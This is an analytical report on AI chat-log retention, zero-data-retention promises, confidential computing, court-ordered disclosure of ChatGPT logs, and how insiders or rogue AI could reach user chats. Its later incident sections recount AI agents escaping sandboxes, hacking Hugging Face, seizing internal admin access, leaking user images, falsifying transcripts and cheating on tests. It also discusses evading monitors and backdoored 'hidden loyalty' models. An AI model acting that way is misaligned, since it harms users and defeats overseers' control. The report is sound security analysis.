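On 9 June 2026, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as Covered Models, its category for models that could do unusual harm if misused. It would keep everything customers sent to these models, and the models' replies, for 30 days. The rule also applied to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and overrode existing zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers who wanted to keep ZDR could stay on older models. Anthropic later exempted the latest version of Opus, another of its models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

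Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Any single variation may look odd but harmless. Someone using a company's stolen login is similarly hard to detect, because each request looks ordinary and only the overall pattern differs from the real customer's.

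Customers objected over confidentiality. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see non-public information, privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that many of them accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting Anthropic store their data meant notifying their own customers and reworking contracts.

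OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August. It agreed that some threats show up only over time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters. In her example, somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could be innocent, but together they might indicate a planned attack.

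In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated software compares related conversations while the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only an alert with a category and a severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version, then in development, in which OpenAI stores the text but the customer holds the keys.

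Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and have their own staff review alerts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on the Fable models, but only for their internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this temporary option.

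OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The company had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its API documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. Anthropic planned to release an early version of its own system on 23 November, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

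The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the minimum and lists two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company designated on 9 November. Businesses that adopt the new safeguards must still keep 30 days of records, but can now store them themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that individual subscribers don't get this choice.

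The case for comparing requests over time is convincing in principle, though neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks this catches. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic also did not argue that 30 days in particular was necessary. The claim that the developer had to hold the records is weaker, because the companies themselves say software can look for the same patterns while the text is in a customer's account. Good monitoring therefore does not require a central archive that a compromised developer could search.

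### What the promise is worth after a compromise

Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer that keeps a bank's prompts for 30 days. After one day, the intruder could have 31 days of the bank's text, including that day's live traffic, compared with one day under ZDR. After a year, the totals would be 395 days and 365 days, a difference of only about 8%. ZDR therefore protects well against a quick theft but poorly against a controller who stays, which is the more important case for a takeover.

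One day of live traffic can also reveal more than that day's work, because each new message is sent with the earlier turns of its conversation. If the bank's lawyers had discussed a negotiation in the same conversation for months and then added one line, much of that history would pass through the server again.

Secret copying would need little storage. At about four bytes a token, the 15 billion tokens a minute that go through OpenAI's API come to roughly 86 terabytes a day, which would fit on three or four of the largest hard disks. A controller interested in only a few ministries and banks would need far less. Customers would not notice, because their answers would arrive as usual.

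ZDR would still have protected text that the developer processed and discarded before the compromise, which neither the controller nor a court could obtain. The court order that suspended deletion at OpenAI exempted ZDR customers. If the controller is one disloyal engineer whose honest colleagues review code changes, the contract also gives those colleagues a reason to ask why a server has started saving a bank's prompts. A controller who had the authority to approve the change, or could hide it, would have much less to fear from them.

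The exceptions to ZDR could also help hide unauthorized retention. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even under ZDR, so staff would expect to find some ZDR customers' text on the servers. Someone who made the classifiers flag more text could expand this existing store without appearing to create a new one. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model. It promises written notice, but a controller who wanted to stay hidden would have little reason to send it.

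Anthropic promises that only a small set of approved reviewers can read the records it keeps on Covered Models, and that a tamper-proof log records every access. This is a stronger promise than most consumer policies make, but it depends on software that Anthropic itself runs, so a controller might find a way to read the text without triggering a log entry. Eligible customers can request their own access logs, which would help most if the controller could not reach the system that produced them.

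Who runs the machines also matters. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers several companies' models, Anthropic says that Amazon is the data processor, meaning the company that handles customers' text. Someone who controlled Anthropic would then also have to get into Amazon's systems, or wait for Amazon to pass the text on.

It is unclear whether Amazon passes retained data for the Covered Models to Anthropic. Anthropic says the data stays in Amazon's environment. But in mid-June, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, told customers in *Data retention* that Bedrock shares prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic, which keeps them for up to 30 days. One of these accounts may be out of date. If Amazon's account is right, a compromised Anthropic would also hold these customers' prompts and outputs.

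### What customer-held keys protect

Developers routinely encrypt stored text, but this offers little protection when they also have the keys. With customer-held keys, the developer stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys through a separate service. The developer's software must send that service a request each time it needs to unlock a record. The customer can refuse these requests and keep its own log of them.

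For a customer worried about a compromised developer, the key service's log of requests may be nearly as useful as the encryption. If someone controlling the developer tried to open two years of a ministry's files in one night, the log could show a burst of requests while nobody was at work, and the ministry could cut off access. A more patient controller could copy each record when an employee opened it, and the log would show only normal use. This would be slow and would miss old files that nobody opens.

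OpenAI's version, Enterprise Key Management, covers application state, so it protects some of the material that ZDR leaves out, including stored files. It does not protect live traffic, because the model can only process prompts that have been decrypted.

Safety monitoring complicates this, because software must decrypt text before searching it for signs of misuse. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on the customer's stored records in occasional 15-minute scans. The customer receives an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related text.

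A controller at Anthropic therefore couldn't simply browse the bank's archive. But Anthropic writes the scanning software, and each alert reveals a little about what the archive contains. A scanner altered to look for merger talks, for example, could report that they were happening without sending any of the text. The bank might catch this by comparing the alerts with what its staff had written, or by testing new versions of the scanner before running them. A small charity probably doesn't have the people to do that, though a large bank may.

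Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the safeguards give customers "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention (ZDR). That fairly describes what Anthropic's staff can read in storage, but under ZDR nobody needs to keep the text, whereas the new system creates a 30-day archive in the customer's cloud account. For a single bank, that archive is one more thing for a thief to steal. Across thousands of customers, however, separate archives are much safer than one archive at the developer, because a thief would have to break into each account.

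Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing both restrict access to the stored copy of customers' data, but the model still processes the original on a machine the customer does not control. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) therefore overstates what these two systems do when it describes both companies as moving from a promise not to look at customers' data to an architecture in which they cannot see it.

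### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is an attempt to protect text while a model is processing it. In a typical design, it works like this:

1. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it, so that neither the machine's operating system nor its administrators can read what is inside.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in that area. A change to the software changes the fingerprint.
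3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret key tied to the chip. This is called remote attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can open it.

*Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026), a presentation by two TikTok engineers, describes this combination of isolated hardware and signed reports as a way to keep prompts from a provider's own employees. The same check can protect the developer's model. In a design from Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the weights stay encrypted until the protected area passes attestation. Red Hat also warns that the protection must extend to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a large model's computation, since text sent from the protected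 area to an ordinary GPU would be exposed again.

Checking the server software's fingerprint before sending data restrains a controller who is already inside the company, which a contract does not. If the controller changed the software to save prompts, the fingerprint would change and the customer's software would refuse to send anything. The protection fails if the approved version already contains a way to leak text, or if the controller also writes the software that does the checking. Business customers can write their own checking software, but consumers usually rely on the developer's app.

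Apple, Google and Meta all run systems of this kind, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software, and an iPhone will send a request only to a server whose fingerprint appears in a public log. Outside researchers can therefore examine the software and see when Apple changes it. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple and makes it harder to single out one person's traffic.

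Google's Private AI Compute applies similar ideas to its Gemini models, which run on Google's own AI chips. When Google introduced it in November 2025, outsiders had a technical description from the company and a review by the security firm NCC Group. Reviewers can find mistakes that a fingerprint would not reveal, but they examine only one version of the system. A public log of every release is therefore stronger evidence of what the servers are running a year later.

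Users of such systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the relay operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, according to the LessWrong post. Apple designs its own server chips, so someone with complete control of Apple might be able to change the software and also forge the signed reports. Secret access is harder if the developer buys its chips from another company, because a forger would probably need the chipmaker's help or a flaw in its chips. However, researchers have broken protected memory before, especially with physical access to the machine.

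OpenAI is testing confidential computing for business customers. It presented Private Inference on 29 September and began a trial with a small group of them on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It has not disclosed the system's technical details, testers or launch date (IT之家, *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*). It is too early to say how much customers will be able to check. For now, nearly all the traffic described in this section goes through machines whose operators could read it.

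Software updates may be the hardest part. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists them with appeals and incident handling as open problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. If a developer changes its server software every week, someone outside the company has to decide every week whether the new version is safe. Customers who automatically approve every version would learn only that the server runs the developer's software, and a compromised developer could publish a version that leaks their data.

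Confidential computing also does little to prevent manipulation by the model itself. A fingerprint can show that the weights are the approved ones, but not what the developer trained them to do. A model with a hidden loyalty would still read an official's draft inside the protected memory, and it could slant its advice without leaking any data. The developer's honest staff would find the manipulation harder to detect because they could not read the conversations.

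## Court orders to preserve and hand over ChatGPT logs

A court order can override a company's data retention policy, as happened in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles. A federal court in Manhattan has since combined 16 such suits by newspapers and authors, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's stored conversations for copied text. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled on what OpenAI had to keep and hand over, and District Judge Sidney Stein heard objections to her rulings.

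### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025, Wang refused the plaintiffs' request that OpenAI preserve all its logs. She asked instead whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. The company replied that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws in many countries gave them a right to it. By May, the plaintiffs had argued that the number of deleted chats was significant, and OpenAI still had not said whether it would save any of them voluntarily.

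*Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order did not require OpenAI to remove names from the saved logs.

The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI would normally have deleted after 30 days. In a letter to Wang dated 14 May, OpenAI (2025) protested that she was making it disregard commitments to individuals, businesses, schools and governments. After a later hearing clarified the scope, OpenAI told customers that the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without a zero-data-retention contract, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

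OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang doubted that deleted chats were like the rest. In a further *Order* (Wang, 2025) on 16 May, she repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which somebody uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Stein agreed on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

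People also delete chats because they regret what they wrote, so an archive of deleted chats probably contains more material usable for blackmail per conversation than an ordinary one. It would still contain a lot of dull material, such as routine API traffic.

TechRound reports that some users tried to join the case to protect their data, but Wang ruled that they were not parties and could not object. She tried to reassure them at a hearing on 27 May, where she repeated that the data would not become public and said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

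### What stayed after September 2025

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Suppose a user in Chicago deleted a chat about her divorce on 20 May 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 19 June. Under the agreement, it would still have had to keep the chat after September, even if she had written it in 2023. For a user in Paris who deleted the same kind of chat that day, the order would have delayed erasure by a few months.

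An intruder who broke in that September could have found chats that users had deleted in June, which OpenAI would normally have erased long before. The order also gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to stop erasing chats. A disloyal insider who wanted to accumulate deleted chats would usually have to hide from colleagues that erasure had stopped, but during those months colleagues would have expected it.

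OpenAI had to store the archive separately, which probably made it harder to reach than ordinary chat histories, but this would hardly have stopped someone who controlled the company's security systems.

The agreement also required OpenAI to keep preserving data for certain accounts linked to website domains that the plaintiffs had flagged (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). TechRound counts more than 90 domains, including those of the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the news aggregator NewsNow. OpenAI can therefore pick out accounts by the organisation they are linked to, presumably through email addresses. Somebody in control of the company could do the same for a ministry or a rival firm, although this would miss staff who signed up with a private address.

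### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

Separately, the plaintiffs wanted to read a sample of the conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. In a memorandum of December 2025, OpenAI (2025) recounts how the two sides settled on its size:

- In May 2025, the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations.
- In June, OpenAI offered up to 20 million.
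- The news organisations then asked Wang to order 120 million, but eventually accepted 20 million.
- In August, they chose the conversations from a list that showed metadata, such as dates, but not the text.

The plaintiffs said they would keep asking for a larger sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

The sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) reports that it also left out temporary and deleted chats. The plaintiffs therefore got conversations that users had left in their accounts, not a sample of the archive that the preservation order created.

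Sources disagree about what share of OpenAI's records the 20 million logs made up. National Law Review gives 0.5%, which implies a total of 4 billion conversations. But the same article, like Wang's orders, refers to "tens of billions". If that means at least 20 billion, the share is at most 0.1%. *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) gives less than 0.05%, which implies more than 40 billion. The 0.5% figure is probably the result of a misplaced decimal point, and Anderson Kill's figure of 1% is even further off.

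A total above 40 billion conversations is better evidence of retention than the privacy policies, because it describes what OpenAI actually had on its systems. It does not show how many people the conversations cover, or how many of those people hold important posts. Divided evenly among a billion users, that would be about 40 conversations each, but heavy users would have far more.

### How hard the archive is to search

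OpenAI compresses conversations before moving them into long-term offline storage, where only limited metadata stays searchable. OpenAI told the court that it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations to find every chat that mentions The New York Times. The same work would slow down a controller who wanted to find everyone who had ever confessed to a crime.

A controller with a particular target would have an easier task. OpenAI must be able to retrieve a user's old chats when she opens her history, so the controller could presumably look up one official's chats by account without searching the whole archive.

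The plaintiffs dispute part of OpenAI's account. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked for sanctions and accused the company of hiding for two years that it had tools for finding their content in training data and ChatGPT's outputs. If they are right, searching the conversations may have been easier than OpenAI said. The plaintiffs have an interest in making the search sound easy, just as OpenAI had in making it sound difficult.

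### What de-identification removed

By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had spent two and a half months decompressing the 20 million conversations and running them through software that removed direct identifiers. The *Order* of 7 November (Wang) called the process "exhaustive" and required OpenAI to hand over the whole sample within seven days of finishing it.

The de-identification process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers. According to OpenAI's memorandum, it was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as a medical history, a trading strategy or confidential source code. The company added that de-identification cannot guarantee anonymity, since reporters had once identified who had written a set of anonymised search queries.

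OpenAI also argued that whole conversations reveal more than fragments. Wang had taken guidance from a California court's order that Anthropic give music publishers a sample of five million records, but each of those records was a single prompt and its answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI compared reading a full chat to eavesdropping on an entire conversation instead of five seconds of it. The comparison is fair, since a user may mention her job in one message and her illness ten messages later.

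Under a protective order, the plaintiffs can search the sample but cannot copy or print anything that is not directly relevant to the case, according to OpenAI's account in Belanger (2026), *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

These safeguards make the sample a poor source of blackmail material, because a blackmailer needs to know whose chats they are and OpenAI did not hand over the account details. Somebody in control of OpenAI could already read the original chats with the accounts attached, so the handover would give them nothing new. The sample matters more because it is another place from which chats could leak or be stolen by outsiders with no access to OpenAI.

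### Why the judges ordered all of it

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed a narrower handover. It would search the sample of 20 million conversations for passages from the plaintiffs' work, hand over the conversations that matched, and describe the rest with automated labels. The plaintiffs had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. By this estimate, handing over the whole sample would disclose at least 16,000 other conversations for every directly relevant one.

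OpenAI warned that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of private chats. In a letter to Wang that Willison (2025) quotes, it said that courts do not let people who sue Google read millions of strangers' Gmail accounts. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had let the Times keep its own chat logs private.

Wang answered that the unrelated chats were evidence too. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The defence relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to newspapers, and she reasoned that the plaintiffs could test that claim only by seeing what people use ChatGPT for. On 4 December she extended the handover to the class plaintiffs, who are suing on behalf of a wider group, so another set of lawyers and experts would get the same text.

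Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but found that the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order were enough to protect it. According to Belanger, he also rejected OpenAI's argument that Wang had to choose the least burdensome option or explain why she had not.

OpenAI had relied on an appeals court ruling in a securities case, which stopped a judge from ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein said the ChatGPT case was different because users "voluntarily submitted their communications", according to National Law Review. Users did give their text to OpenAI voluntarily, but it is harder to say that they volunteered it to a newspaper's expert witnesses, and a user who read only the retention policy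 is unlikely to have expected that.

### Another 88 million

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. The two sides had to agree on how to de-identify them, according to the order as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles.

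*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered", more than two years after the case began. In the same order, Wang found that OpenAI's designated witness had come to his deposition poorly prepared. If the people answering for OpenAI did not know about 88 million conversations, the company's inventory of its records was incomplete. Honest staff would then find it hard to protect every copy, or to notice that somebody had made a new one. But companies sometimes have tactical reasons to be slow in finding evidence, so the delay does not prove that nobody at OpenAI knew.

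Including the earlier sample, the orders cover 108 million conversations, or less than 0.3% of a total of more than 40 billion. Microsoft, the other defendant, has agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its assistant, Copilot.

The plaintiffs' complaints about missing logs are some of the better evidence that deletion works. Belanger reports that they accuse OpenAI of destroying about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued, and that they have asked whether it can recover those chats. Later filings allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite orders from two judges and replaced more than a million logs that the news organisations had requested with different ones, according to New York Daily News' *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence*. If these one-sided claims are accurate, a great many conversations are probably beyond the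 reach of a controller as well as the court.

As of 2 November 2026, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of the plaintiffs' work was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). An appeal could prolong the case and the need to keep evidence.

### Criminal cases and privilege

Criminal cases are better evidence than the copyright litigation that chats can incriminate a named person, because criminal investigators usually need to know who wrote a chat and the copyright plaintiffs do not.

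In a federal warrant that a court in Maine unsealed in October 2025, investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The user, the suspected administrator of a child abuse website, had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. A compromised developer could match prompts to an account in the same way without a warrant, using any sentence that a target had quoted from a chat to someone else.

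The same month, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Their complaint says he had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Prosecutors treated the question as an attempt to create an innocent explanation. A frightened witness could also ask it, and a model used to search millions of chats for confessions would have to classify such questions without the other evidence that investigators had collected.

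*United States v. Heppner* (2026) concerned much fuller material. The defendant, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work through his possible defences without being instructed to by his lawyers. Federal agents seized the resulting documents when they searched his home. He tried to keep them from prosecutors by claiming attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

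Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in February 2026. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The work-product claim failed because the defendant's lawyers had not directed the work.

Courts do not all agree on whether ChatGPT logs are protected. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), an employment case in Michigan, a magistrate judge treated a plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as protected work product. The plaintiff was representing herself, with no lawyer to direct her, and the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed her thoughts.

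Privilege would offer little protection against a blackmailer in any case. It limits what a court can compel and admit, but a threat to send someone's defence strategy to prosecutors or a newspaper could frighten them even if no judge would allow it as evidence. *Heppner* is more useful as an example of what an intelligent person with a lot to lose typed into an assistant.

Even so, the agents in *Heppner* got the documents from the defendant's side, not from Anthropic's archive, so the case does not show what Anthropic still held. All three criminal cases also began with a suspect. Investigators knew roughly what to look for and had other evidence to check the chats against. A controller who started with only the archive would first have to find the incriminating chats, and these cases do not show how common such chats are.

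## Incidents that show whether an intruder or a rogue system would reach the records

A court can order a developer to hand over chats, but a misaligned model, a disloyal employee or an outside intruder has to get access some other way. Each of the three has made some progress toward this in recent years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that it had tried to cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped the sandboxes, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

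Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). They downloaded four private collections of code and obtained keys to cloud accounts and the staff messaging service. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

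Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to unusual activity on the research network, but they let the test continue. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI connected them to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Staff reported that they had shut down all models of the type responsible by 23 July, but then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. The twelve days from 8 to 20 July would have been plenty of time to copy a few officials' chats if the agents had been able to reach any.

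Stix and colleagues could only guess that internal models run with weaker safeguards than public ones, but the July tests support their guess. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it was not running the software that monitors models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so a different kind of attack would be a fairer test.

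### Access to OpenAI's own systems

On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model gained administrator access to a group of servers in OpenAI's research environment. According to the technical report, they also obtained login tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and control access to its cloud. An alert came the same day, and early on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

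OpenAI says none of this affected customer data, which is plausible because the servers ran agents' virtual computers, and a company would normally keep users' chats elsewhere. Administrator access to a research system is also well short of effective control of the company. But stolen tokens can sometimes open other systems, and California, which later sued OpenAI, alleges that agents gained administrator access to "critical systems", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

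Outsiders have little way to settle the matter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their remit did not include the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

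### Images from ChatGPT users

User data did get out in another episode. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites in 53 instances, under unlisted links. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. OpenAI got most of the images taken down. It would not say whether they showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. The number of users affected is also unclear, since one person could have supplied several images.

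The agents could get these images without breaking into a database. OpenAI trains its models partly on content from consumers who have not opted out, so copies of that content were already available where internal models work. OpenAI does not train on business data by default.

This small leak is more relevant to the question of access than the much larger attack on Hugging Face, because it shows that a model can reach users' content without controlling the system that stores their chat histories. OpenAI de-identifies content before training, so the images would still have been poor material for blackmail, though people familiar with its practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that the process might miss something. An image can also identify someone by itself if it shows a face or a passport.

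### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

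None of this resembles a search for compromising material. The agents' plans to influence people were also very mild. OpenAI reports that one agent proposed sending "ONE polite email" to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Some agents refused to take part in the attack.

The July tests are good evidence that agents will exceed their authorised access, but they provide almost none about whether agents would use private information against people. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test has no use for private information such as the details of a minister's divorce. The same persistence might be dangerous if an agent's task depended on changing somebody's mind, but the July tests did not involve such a task.

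Agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and they falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. This gives a reason to doubt the records that a company would use to investigate. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than the security team. But a misaligned model hiding that it had read users' chats would have a stronger reason to falsify its transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, because the transcripts, more than a thousand of them, were too long for three people to read.

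### How quickly companies notice

Other developers have had similar problems. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. According to Seetharaman and colleagues, the Hugging Face incident prompted Google and Meta to look for similar behaviour, and both found it.

Some of these incidents went unnoticed for months. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox.

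On 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that the training run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically.

In two hours, a model using 1% of OpenAI's API capacity could read the chats of about 1.35 million people, if each user had the ten thousand words in storage assumed earlier. It could read those of 535 legislators in about three seconds. The model would first need access to the chats and the names that go with them, and none of the agents in these incidents is known to have had both. If a model did get both, even a fast alert might come too late to protect a short list of targets.

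### Employees who looked people up

Human insiders have a clearer record of searching for particular people, although the best-documented cases come from other technology companies.

US prosecutors say that Ali Alzabarah, an engineer at Twitter, looked up the data of more than 6,000 users for Saudi Arabia between May and November 2015. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which can help identify an anonymous critic. His job did not require access to any of it. Twitter's managers confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022, a jury convicted his former colleague Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an agent of the Saudi government.

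Uber employees could track cars and passengers through an internal tool called "God View". In 2014, a manager in New York used it to look up a journalist's trips without her permission. Uber then set up software to monitor how employees used passengers' data, but the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, alleged in 2017 that the company had stopped using the software within a year. The number of passengers whose trips employees looked up is not public.

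The Twitter case comes closest to what a compromised developer would do, because the insider worked for a government and picked his targets. He needed about six months to look up 6,000 accounts, but his sponsors presumably cared about only a fraction of them. They would have learned much more from chat logs than they did from phone numbers. The Uber case shows that a company may introduce monitoring after a scandal and let it lapse once public attention fades.

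Public examples of employees misusing chats at an AI developer are much harder to find. These companies may have learned from older scandals and restricted access, or they may have missed abuse or chosen not to announce it. Rules on insiders are also usually written for humans. Apollo Research points out that most of the US government's insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI model that misuses chats.

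### Outside intruders and open databases

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. The number of people affected is unknown because one person can generate many log entries. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether an attacker found the database before Wiz did.

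In OpenAI's best-known leak through a supplier, an intruder copied data in November 2025 from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the data did not include chats, passwords or payment details. It did not say how many customers were affected. These details would not be enough for blackmail, but they could help an intruder who had obtained chats separately to match account identifiers to people.

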